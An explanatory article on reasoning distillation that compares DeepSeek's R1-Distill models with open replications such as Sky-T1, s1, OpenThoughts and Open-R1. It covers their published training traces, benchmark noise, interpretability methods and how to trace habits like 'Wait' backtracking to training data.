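# Open replications of reasoning distillation: what published training traces show about R1-Distill findings

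## Distilled reasoning models and their unpublished training data

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of intermediate thinking, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller models, the R1-Distill models, that it had taught to imitate R1's output. It used reasoning distillation, in which a teacher model writes traces and answers to a set of questions and a student model learns to reproduce them through supervised fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on fixed examples). The student does not go through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced R1.

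DeepSeek released the weights of the six R1-Distill models but not the roughly 800,000 examples used to train them. Anyone can therefore study the models, but nobody outside DeepSeek can check a finding against the text they learned from. Other projects, including Sky-T1, s1, OpenThoughts and Open-R1, have trained similar models and published the training traces. Researchers can use these models to test whether a finding on R1-Distill also holds when the training text is public.

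### From the teacher's output to the student's weights

Language models generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) represents a reasoning model's response as $y = y_{\text{CoT}} \oplus y_{\text{ans}}$, meaning the tokens of the trace followed by the tokens of the answer. R1 encloses the trace in a pair of markers, so a program can separate it from the answer.

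R1 learned to write such traces in stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, trained only by reinforcement learning, without examples of good reasoning. It attempted each question 16 times, and simple rules rewarded correct final answers and thinking that stayed inside the markers. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its responses grew longer, and it began interrupting itself. One intermediate version broke off an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." But the traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore had annotators rewrite some traces in a conversational style and a language model rewrite more in the same style, then fine-tuned on the results before returning to reinforcement learning.

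Distillation skips the trial and error. The teacher answers a large set of questions, the developer throws out responses that fail some check, and the student trains on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise the next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

$D$ is the set of examples kept after selection, $x$ is a question, and $y$ is the teacher's response, including both the trace and the answer. $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the teacher's next token. The loss is an average because the sum is divided by $N$, the total number of response tokens in $D$. A token to which the student assigned probability 0.5 adds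 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it assigned 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest on the teacher's tokens to which the student assigned low probability.

The formula has no term for correctness, so the student learns a wrong step in a trace exactly as it learns a right one, and correctness enters only through the choice of $D$. The student also trains only on the teacher's text, whereas older forms of distillation had the student match the teacher's probabilities. This is why Sebastian Raschka, in his newsletter Ahead of AI, described R1-Distill as "not distillation in the traditional sense". Training on text alone makes the work easier to replicate, because anyone who has the text has everything the teacher passed to the student.

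DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could do as well without a teacher. The 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The same model scored 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples instead.

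### What DeepSeek disclosed and what it withheld

The *Nature* supplement is also the fullest account of the training data. DeepSeek counts 804,745 examples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,124 in science, 10,395 in logic and 177,812 in general tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. It rounds these to 600,000 reasoning and 200,000 general examples. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the examples but about 92% of the tokens, because their responses are long.

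For the reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones. Where a fixed rule could not decide correctness, DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, compared the response with a reference answer. DeepSeek also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The responses came from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) of R1 after its first stage of reinforcement learning. Most of the general examples came from V3's fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek prompted V3 to write traces for some of them. The usual description of the students as trained on "R1 outputs", which the same supplement also uses, is therefore slightly imprecise.

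All six students went through two to three passes over these data, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per example and no reinforcement learning afterwards. They differ in their starting models:

| Student | Starting model | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
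| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Qwen and Llama are families of open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, and the number in each name gives the parameter count in billions. Only the largest student began from an "Instruct" model, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. The two smallest began from models specialised in mathematics.

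DeepSeek released the weights, code for running them and a data sample. It did not publish the prompts, the traces or the filtering code. The supplement includes three complete examples out of 804,745. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), who track such claims for the European Open Source AI Index, judged in the month of the release that DeepSeek's models were at best "open weights". *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, an overview from August 2026, still uses the round figure from the model cards for the size of the training set.

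Counts by subject are enough to answer only some questions about the students. Zhao and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-70B beat its starting model on the data-analysis tasks of the LiveBench benchmark, 56.95 to 51.75, and attributed this to the abundance of code-formatted data in the training set. About 26% of the examples are code. But these tasks involve reformatting tables and handling structured files, and outsiders can't look up how many of the examples resemble that work.

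Unpublished data also make it hard to check for contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. DeepSeek says that its mathematical fine-tuning data come only from competitions before 2023 and that it removed text sharing a ten-word sequence with a test question, but it concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. If the prompts were published, anyone could search them for paraphrased test questions.

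### Where does "Wait" come from?

R1-Distill models often write "Wait" and then recheck or abandon their previous step. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five of these models with five ordinary models on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and a larger share of their sentences involved backtracking. Even if a researcher found the part of the network that drives this behavior, the weights would not show where it came from, and at least three explanations would fit.

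The obvious explanation for the distilled models' use of "Wait" is that they copied it from their training data. Two of the three printed examples contain the word, and the trace for a beginner's coding exercise contains it three times. But DeepSeek picked those examples, and three are too few to show how common the word is. DeepSeek also wrote a conversational, first-person, self-checking style into R1's early training data. It is referring to this style when it cautions that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

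The habit may also predate distillation. Base models learn from web text, and DeepSeek reports that the web pages used to train its own base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. When it wanted a model that had certainly never seen a reasoning trace, it used Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The Qwen students all start from the later Qwen2.5. Anyone can partly test this explanation without DeepSeek's data by sampling from the public starting models and counting how often the habit appears. Venhoff and colleagues made a similar comparison, but mostly with instruction-tuned versions of the starting models, such as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for a student that began as Qwen2.5-14B. Even a low count would not rule out the explanation, because fine-tuning can bring out a habit that a model has but seldom shows.

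Keeping only correct responses can also change how often a word appears in the training data, without any change in the teacher. In a hypothetical example, a teacher writes "Wait" in 60% of its responses, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the others. "Wait" then appears in 71% of the responses that are kept. The filter could instead lower the share if "Wait" is concentrated on hard problems that the teacher tends to fail. That is plausible for R1, which by DeepSeek's measurements used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Counting "Wait" in the kept and rejected responses would settle the question, but DeepSeek has published neither set, so even the direction of the effect is unknown.

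### Tools for looking inside a model

Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In most work on reasoning models, researchers read these activations from the residual stream, which Venhoff and colleagues define as the outputs of each layer.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model writes, in order to make some behaviour more or less frequent. The usual recipe subtracts one average from another:

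$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p\in D_+}\mathbf{a}(p) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p\in D_-}\mathbf{a}(p)$$

where $\mathbf{a}(p)$ is the activation on text $p$, $D_+$ holds texts that show the behaviour and $D_-$ holds texts that do not (or, as in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, simply all the texts). If adding $\mathbf{u}$ produces more backtracking and subtracting it produces less, the direction has a causal influence on the behaviour.

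Unlike steering, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require researchers to name the behaviour in advance. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is most active.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns from two models, or several layers, at once. It can show which features a student shares with its starting model. A feature that appears only in the student may have come from distillation.

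Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by leaving each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learning an addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The model then uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training the smallest possible addition (rank 1) means learning 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. All the changes from training are in these small added matrices, which researchers can inspect or switch off.

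### Four benchmarks, and the noise in AIME

Comparisons between student models rely on four tests, including AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems with whole-number answers. MATH500 has 500 easier problems across five levels of difficulty, and DeepSeek reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B already solves 92.8% of them. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which doctoral-level experts with web access score 81.2%.

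LiveCodeBench collects new programming problems from contest sites and runs a model's code against test cases. A model's score depends on the dates of the problems. The OpenThoughts project's paper, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 48.7% on problems from May 2023 to May 2024 and 34.5% on those from June 2024 to January 2025.

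AIME is the most quoted of the four and the noisiest. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has an even chance on each problem and takes the test once, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 points, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of problems. A single run at 50% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 32% to 68%. For the difference between two such models the standard error is about 13 points.

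DeepSeek averages 64 responses per problem, which cuts the sampling error by a factor of eight, to about 1 point at most. This doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing on the same 30 problems. In Guha and colleagues' measurements, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 51.3% on the 2024 exam and 38.0% on the 2025 exam, possibly because the later problems were harder for it or because it had already seen problems similar to the earlier ones.

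Differences in how laboratories run a test can outweigh all this. For the same student, DeepSeek reports 55.5% on AIME 2024 and Guha and colleagues report 51.3%, which is fairly close. On GPQA Diamond, however, DeepSeek reports 49.1% and Guha and colleagues 33.2%. A single run on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points. The prompt, the token limit or the way a script extracts the chosen letter is a more likely cause. A fair comparison between two students needs both scores to come from the same evaluation code.

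## What the open projects released and how their datasets are related

Between January and June 2025, a few research groups released ten open datasets for training student models similar to the R1-Distill models. The groups borrowed heavily from one another, reusing questions, filtering methods and, in one case, several hundred thousand finished traces. Two open students that look like separate replications may therefore share some of their training text.

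### Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos

The earliest of these datasets is slightly older than R1. NovaSky, a group at UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, released the student model Sky-T1-32B-Preview and its training data on 10 January 2025, according to the group's *SkyThought* repository (2025). The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

According to NovaSky's announcement, *Sky-T1*, QwQ answered competition mathematics questions, and programming problems from the public collections APPS and TACO. NovaSky kept only the correct responses, checking mathematics answers against reference solutions and running code against unit tests. It also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite QwQ's traces in a tidier format.

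The rewriting complicates using Sky-T1 to study verbal habits. The student learned from GPT-4o-mini's version of QwQ's thinking, so a "Wait" in the data could have come from either model, and GPT-4o-mini may have deleted others. The rewriting also affected which traces could pass the filter. Before the rewriting, NovaSky's script had to treat the last code block as the solution, and it scored only about 25% of QwQ's APPS answers as correct. Afterward, it scored more than 90% as correct.

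The size of this dataset is slightly uncertain. NovaSky lists 10,000 mathematics examples, 5,000 coding examples and 1,000 science and puzzle examples, which add up to 16,000 rather than the advertised 17,000. Its model card describes 17,000 coding and mathematics responses, plus science data. The science and puzzle examples came ready-made from an earlier project, STILL-2, so the usual description of the data as 17,000 QwQ traces is only roughly right.

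Bespoke Labs, which makes tools for producing training data, released its own version on 22 January, days after R1. It moved the Sky-T1 pipeline into its own software and generated the traces in an hour and a half. *Bespoke-Stratos* lists three changes to the recipe: R1 replaced QwQ as the teacher, the company added R1's traces to the dataset without rewriting them, and GPT-4o-mini replaced Sky-T1's answer parser for judging mathematics solutions.

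Replacing Sky-T1's parser with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised the share of R1's mathematics solutions kept as correct from 25% to 73%. The parser often failed to find the answer in a solution. If GPT-4o-mini's judgments were right, the parser had been discarding about two thirds of the correct solutions because of their formatting. Sky-T1's own mathematics data went through the same parser, but it may have lost a smaller share of correct solutions because GPT-4o-mini had already reformatted them.

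The teacher, the rewriting and the mathematics filter all changed between Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos, so comparing their students can't separate the effect of the teacher from the effects of the other two changes.

### s1K and its second version

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues released a much smaller dataset, s1K, with their paper *s1* at the end of January 2025. They chose 1,000 questions for quality, difficulty and variety, and included one trace per question from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. They later had R1 answer the same questions and published the result as s1K-1.1. They did not require the teacher's final answer to be correct in either version.

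This pair is better than Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos for comparing teachers because its questions are identical. However, Gemini is the only teacher in this group without public weights. Anyone with enough hardware can generate more traces with R1 or QwQ, but once Google withdraws a version of Gemini, nobody outside the company can generate more with it.

### The three OpenThoughts datasets

On 28 January, six days after Bespoke-Stratos, a larger collaboration led by Bespoke Labs and the DataComp community of academic researchers published OpenThoughts-114K. Bespoke Labs says in *Launching the Open Thoughts Project* that it scaled up the strategy behind Bespoke-Stratos. The team took more questions from the sources that Sky-T1 had used, added others, and again had R1 write the traces.

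R1 answered 173,000 questions, and about 114,000 of the responses remained after checking. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* explains that the pipeline ran code against existing test cases and used a language model to compare mathematics answers with the reference solution. Guha and colleagues count 89,000 mathematics examples, 20,000 code examples, 4,000 science examples and 1,000 puzzles. Their pipeline diagram shows no check on the science answers, so "verified" doesn't apply to the whole dataset.

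The team also published the full set of responses as OpenThoughts-Unverified-173k, which may be the most useful release for studying R1's reasoning patterns. Researchers can identify the roughly 59,000 responses that failed the checks and count how often "Wait" appears in the rejected and accepted traces, which is impossible with DeepSeek's own data. The final dataset also includes reference solutions, test cases and separate columns for R1's reasoning and its solution, so a researcher could apply a different filter and train a new student model on the responses that pass.

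Bespoke Labs trained OpenThinker-32B on this dataset with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per example, half of what DeepSeek used. R1's traces for the hardest competition problems are often longer than that, so the model probably wasn't trained on the ends of some of them. Anyone who wants to know exactly what text it was trained on has to apply the same limit to the published data.

OpenThoughts2-1M followed on 3 April. The project's repository, *Curating the best open reasoning datasets* (Open Thoughts, 2025), describes it as a combination of OpenThoughts-114K, data from Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, and new mathematics and code examples. The team tried 26 ways of obtaining questions for the new examples and sampled from the best. Guha and colleagues count about 600,000 verified samples from Open-R1's mathematics data and another 200,000 unverified samples from broader sources, so well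 over half of the dataset came from another project.

The figure of 600,000 doesn't match the name of Open-R1's dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k. Either 220,000 is the number of problems, each with several traces, or the OpenThoughts team also used OpenR1-Math-Raw, a larger public collection of Open-R1's traces.

OpenThoughts3-1.2M, from June 2025, has much less in common with the earlier datasets. Its teacher is QwQ-32B, the full release that followed the preview model used for Sky-T1, and Guha and colleagues selected its question sources in a new round of experiments. It contains 850,000 mathematics examples, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The teacher answered every question 16 times, so the 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions, fewer than in OpenThoughts-114K. Guha and colleagues chose not to filter the answers, so the dataset includes wrong ones and has no separate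 set of rejected answers.

### Open-R1

Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of these models and datasets, set out to reproduce all of R1. Its *Open R1* (2025) describes a three-step plan: replicate the R1-Distill models, replicate the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then train a base model into a finished reasoning model in several stages.

Hugging Face released three datasets for the distillation step, all with R1 as the teacher. OpenR1-Math-220k came out on 10 February. CodeForces-CoTs followed on 11 March with 100,000 solutions to 10,000 competitive programming problems. On 26 May Hugging Face released Mixture-of-Thoughts, with 350,000 verified traces in mathematics, code and science, and a student model, OpenR1-Distill-7B. It chose the mixture by tuning each domain separately and then combining them.

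OpenR1-Distill-7B is the open student closest in design to one of DeepSeek's. According to Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, it starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B does. Hugging Face changed how the model encodes each token's position so that it could train on 32,000 tokens at a time. The main students from the other open projects start from Instruct models. Bespoke Labs writes that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did too, but DeepSeek says it started from the base model, Qwen2.5-32B. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and OpenThinker-32B therefore differ in their starting models as well as their datasets, which affects any comparison between them.

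The table covers every dataset except CodeForces-CoTs, which contains only competitive programming. A dash means that the project has not announced such a release.

| Dataset (2025) | Teacher | Starting model | Examples | Domains | Check on answers | Filtering code | Unfiltered pool | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 data (January) | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17K | Mathematics, code, some science and puzzles | Answer matching, unit tests | Public | — | — |
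| Bespoke-Stratos-17k (January) | R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32B-Instruct | 17K | As Sky-T1 | GPT-4o-mini, unit tests | Public | — | — |
| s1K (January) | Gemini Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1K | Mostly mathematics and science | Correctness not required | Public | Public, 59K | — |
| s1K-1.1 (by April) | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1K | As s1K | Correctness not required | As s1K | None: R1 answered only the chosen 1K | — |
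| OpenThoughts-114K (January) | R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32B-Instruct | 114K | Mathematics, code, science, puzzles | Model as judge, test cases; none for science | Public | Public, 173K | — |
| OpenThoughts2-1M (April) | R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7B student) | 1M | Mostly mathematics and code | Part of the data | Public | — | — |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M (June) | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2M | Mathematics, code, science | None | Promised in the paper | The dataset itself | — |
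| OpenR1-Math-220k (February) | R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 220K | Mathematics | Verified | Generation script public | OpenR1-Math-Raw | — |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts (May) | R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, extended context | 350K | Mathematics, code, science | Verified | Generation script public | — | — (scores after each epoch) |

The last column is the weakest part of the open record. Checkpoints from the middle of fine-tuning would let researchers see when a behavior such as backtracking appears and which internal features appear with it. NovaSky's model list includes three successive stages of Sky-T1-7B, but this is a later model, built to show what reinforcement learning adds to distillation. Hugging Face tested OpenR1-Distill-7B after every pass through the data and published its training logs, so readers can see when its scores rose but not what was happening inside the model.

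Researchers can fill this gap by retraining a student and saving checkpoints. The cost depends heavily on the dataset. NovaSky trained Sky-T1 in 19 hours on eight H100 processors, for about $450. OpenThinker-32B took 2,880 H100 hours, or about $8,500 at the same hourly rate. Open Thoughts trained OpenThinker2-7B, which is less than a quarter the size of OpenThinker-32B, on 256 A100 processors for 36 hours, or 9,216 processor hours.

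### Why agreement between these students can mislead

Bespoke-Stratos-7B, OpenThinker-7B, OpenThinker2-7B and OpenR1-Distill-7B all learned from R1, and their training data overlap. OpenThoughts-114K makes up about 11% of OpenThoughts2-1M, and Open-R1's mathematics data make up about 60% of it. If R1 has an odd way of checking its work, all four models were trained on many examples of it. Finding the same internal direction for backtracking in all four would therefore not count as four independent replications.

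Their starting models are also related. Bespoke-Stratos-7B and the OpenThinker models start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while OpenR1-Distill-7B starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is derived from Qwen2.5-7B according to Hugging Face's model card. Agreement among the four would show that the finding holds when the number of traces and the filtering change, but not that it holds for another teacher or model family.

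Sky-T1, the original s1 and OpenThinker3-7B would make a better test because they learned from QwQ or Gemini, so a pattern they share with the R1 students is unlikely to be a quirk of R1's prose. The pattern could still come from Qwen, because every student in the table starts from a Qwen2.5 model. None of these open students has the same starting model as R1-Distill-Llama-8B. To replicate a finding made on that model, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on one of the public datasets would be more informative than testing a fifth Qwen student.

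The projects also share people and software. Muennighoff and Tatsunori Hashimoto co-wrote both the s1 paper and the paper by Guha and colleagues, and Bespoke Labs contributed to four of the ten datasets. This doesn't make their results wrong, but the groups are likely to share assumptions about what good reasoning data look like. NovaSky, Bespoke Labs and the OpenThoughts team all trained student models with the same public package, LLaMA-Factory, so a fault in how it prepares long examples could affect several of those models.

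Because the datasets are related, some of them differ in only one or two ways. s1K and s1K-1.1 have the same questions but different teachers. OpenThoughts-114K is a filtered subset of a larger pool from the same teacher. Pairs like these are more useful than independent projects for learning what a particular part of the pipeline does.

### What remains unknown with the traces in hand

All of the students began as Qwen models, and Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's training text. The open traces can therefore show that "Wait" appeared thousands of times in a student's fine-tuning data, but they cannot show whether the starting model had already learned to use it that way from web text.

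To limit contamination, Guha and colleagues removed training questions that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test question or closely resembled one character by character. They tuned this filter on 3,092 planted test questions, some of them reworded. It missed 12 of these and discarded 1.4% of clean questions. Anyone can repeat such a search on the published data, but it cannot detect test questions that Qwen may have seen in pretraining.

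The teachers' training data isn't public either. DeepSeek described R1's training but didn't release the data, and NovaSky's comparison of reasoning models lists QwQ-32B-Preview as having public weights but no public data, code or technical report. A researcher can therefore trace a student's phrase to the teacher's text, but can't tell from the student's training data whether the teacher learned it from a human annotator, another model's output or reinforcement learning.

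Most of the projects also discarded some traces. The announced releases for Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos don't include the rejected ones. Both teachers have public weights, so researchers could send each project's questions to its teacher again and apply the same filter. This would give a good estimate of how often rejected traces contain "Wait", but it wouldn't recover the original text, because the models sample at random.

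### The projects in 2026

Reasoning distillation is no longer the main work of any of the three groups that built the larger datasets. Hugging Face declared Open-R1's distillation step complete on 26 May 2025, in the last entry on the project's news list. The repository has code for reinforcement learning, but Hugging Face has not announced there that it finished either of the remaining steps. The project delivered the replicated R1-Distill models it promised, but it hasn't produced an open counterpart of R1 itself.

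NovaSky's last Sky-T1 models date from February 2025. The models it lists from May onward are mostly agents, which carry out tasks such as web research or fixing software, and the latest dates from October. The Sky-T1 repository was last changed on 12 July 2025, according to OpenTrain's *LLMs can easily learn to reason from demonstrations*, a page in an index of research code. OpenTrain checked the repository in June 2026 and warned that the code might conflict with newer versions of the software it depends on. Open-R1 has the same weakness because its instructions require a specific version of PyTorch. Both datasets are still usable as plain text, but retraining the original students exactly will get harder.

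*OpenThoughts* appeared in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. The Open Thoughts team now describes reasoning data as its first project and says it is working on training data for agents. It has already published a set of about 94,000 examples for this, along with 32-billion-parameter students trained on 316, 1,000, 3,160 and 10,000 examples. A similar series trained on reasoning data would be very useful for studying how reasoning habits develop as the data grow, but these students were trained to act as agents.

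## Matching an open model to its R1-Distill counterpart

Suppose researchers find that adding a certain direction to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's activations makes the model backtrack more. They want to know whether the model learned this from R1's traces. They can't read DeepSeek's training data, but they can run three tests on open student models. The tests range from using a finished model to training new ones, and those that take more work support stronger conclusions.

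### Three tests, from weakest to strongest

The easiest test is to repeat the measurement on an open student such as OpenR1-Distill-7B. If a similar direction turns up there and has the same effect, training on data of the published kind is enough to produce it in a model with that starting point. This wouldn't show that DeepSeek's hidden data produced the direction in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which could have acquired it some other way, for example from general-purpose examples that the open dataset lacks. The researchers should also measure Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting model of both students. If the direction already exists there, distillation may have had little to do with it.

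Researchers learn much less from a failed replication. The two student models differ in several ways besides the text of their traces, and any of these differences could have caused the failure.

The next test is to look for the behavior in the open student's training traces. If the traces contain a lot of backtracking, the student could have learned it by imitation. Counts can strengthen this evidence. If, hypothetically, backtracking appeared in 60% of the traces, 55% of the student's responses and 5% of the starting model's, the student's rate would be hard to explain without imitation. If the behavior never appears in the traces, the student can't have copied it from them. Establishing that it never appears requires searching for different phrasings, because a search for "Wait" alone will miss "Hold on" and "Let me double-check".

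Some findings have no obvious counterpart in the training text. For instance, a sparse autoencoder feature is a pattern of activations, not a phrase. Researchers can still run the student over the traces it was trained on and read the passages where the feature is most active.

Retraining on edited traces is the strongest test because it changes the suspected cause directly. The researchers remove the backtracking from the traces, train one student on the edited version and another on the original, and keep everything else the same. If the student trained on edited traces backtracks much less, the deleted passages caused the habit in the other student. If both backtrack equally often, a student can develop or keep the habit without those passages.

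The edits need a control, because deleting text also shortens the traces. When Guha and colleagues stripped the self-reflection from 12,000 traces, the average length fell from about 11,600 tokens to about 300, so the lower scores could come from the missing self-reflection or from the shorter traces. A third student, trained on traces with the same amount of other text removed, would help separate the two effects. Training each student more than once would also help, since Guha and colleagues report that scores vary between training runs even on a fixed dataset.

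Even a clean retraining result directly applies only to the open student. Extending it to R1-Distill requires an argument that the two models are alike in whatever matters for the effect, so it helps to choose a student that closely matches its counterpart.

### Differences that can make a repeat fail

The starting model is probably the most important difference. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while most of the other 7B open students began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for both models before distillation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better on AIME 2024 (20.7% versus 12.3%) and worse on MATH500 (64.3% versus 77.1%).

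Such differences persist after distillation. Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3. The Qwen student scored 54.3% on AIME 2024 and the Llama student 37.0%, although they were almost level on LiveCodeBench, at 43.7% and 44.4%. The Llama student is also the closest open counterpart of R1-Distill-Llama-8B so far, but the match is loose because it started from the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B and learned from QwQ.

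Two projects that both name R1 as the teacher may have used different versions of it. DeepSeek took its reasoning examples from a checkpoint of R1 that had not finished training, whereas the open projects that name R1 used the released model. If the last stage of training changed how often R1 backtracks, students of the two versions would learn to backtrack at different rates. The difference between teachers is larger for s1 and OpenThinker3-7B, whose traces came from Gemini and QwQ, respectively.

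Dataset size ranges from 1,000 examples in s1K to 1.2 million in OpenThoughts3, with DeepSeek's 804,745 toward the upper end. Developers often compensate for small datasets with more epochs, or passes through the data. Guha and colleagues used 13 epochs for fewer than 1,000 examples, seven for roughly 1,000 to 3,000, and five for anything larger. DeepSeek used two to three. A student model trained on the same trace seven times may have memorized some of its wording, so an odd phrase in its output could come from a single example rather than a general pattern in the teacher's writing.

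About 22% of DeepSeek's examples cover general tasks, and the main open datasets have no comparable component. This gap probably affects refusals and conversational tone more than algebra. DeepSeek also added traces to only some of its general examples, so R1-Distill had a chance to learn when to answer without thinking, unlike a student trained only on long traces.

A chat template is the fixed text that software puts around a question and response, including the markers that open and close the trace. OpenThinker-7B learned Sky-T1's markers instead of R1's. Guha and colleagues retrained it with R1's markers and judged the results roughly equivalent. Scores were roughly equivalent on most tests, but the LiveCodeBench score fell from 41.8% to 33.6%. LiveCodeBench has 511 problems, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain an 8-point drop. Chance differences between the two training runs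 may account for some of it.

Templates can also distort experiments on a model's internals. Hugging Face warns that the template supplied with the R1-Distill models omits the contents of the reasoning block and begins each new response with the block's opening marker. Researchers who pass a finished response back through this template to read the model's activations could lose the trace without noticing. They could then find a clear backtracking feature in an open student whose template keeps the trace, but none in R1-Distill.

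Traces longer than the training context length are cut off before the end. OpenThinker-32B was trained with about half of DeepSeek's token limit, so some of its traces probably lost their endings, including the closing marker and the answer. A student trained on many cut-off traces has fewer examples of how to finish, and researchers might mistake the effect for a tendency to overthink.

### The closest pair

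OpenR1-Distill-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B agree on more of these points than any other pair. The values for the open model come from Hugging Face's model card.

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OpenR1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with altered position encoding |
| Teacher | Unfinished checkpoint of R1; DeepSeek-V3 for general tasks | Released R1 |
| Examples | 804,745 | 350,000 |
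| Domains | Mathematics, code, science, logic, general tasks | Mathematics, code, science |
| Answer filtering | Correct responses only, for reasoning examples | Verified traces |
| Maximum length | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Epochs | 2 to 3 | 5 |
| Initial learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The difference in dataset size is less serious than it looks because the two students trained on a similar number of examples, counting repeats. Five passes over 350,000 examples make 1.75 million, and two to three passes over DeepSeek's data make 1.6 to 2.4 million. However, the open student trained on fewer distinct traces, with more repeats of each.

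The altered position encoding needs some explanation. Qwen models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers inside the attention mechanism. For a token at position $m$, pair $i$ turns through the angle

$$\theta_i(m) = m\, b^{-2i/d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions that the rotation covers and $b$ is a constant called the base. Hugging Face raised $b$ from 10,000 to 300,000, which slows the rotations and lets the model handle positions far beyond its original limit. Values of 100,000 and 500,000 gave similar scores. Equal scores don't guarantee equal internals, though, because the change affects attention in every layer. Anyone comparing the two students' activations should measure Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both values of $b$ first, to see how much of a difference comes from this alone.

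The models' training also differs in smaller ways. Guha and colleagues report that Hugging Face got lower scores with packing, which joins several examples into one long sequence to save computing time. Their own test gave mixed results, and they suspect that Hugging Face's version cut long traces into pieces. DeepSeek hasn't said enough about its training code for anyone to match these details.

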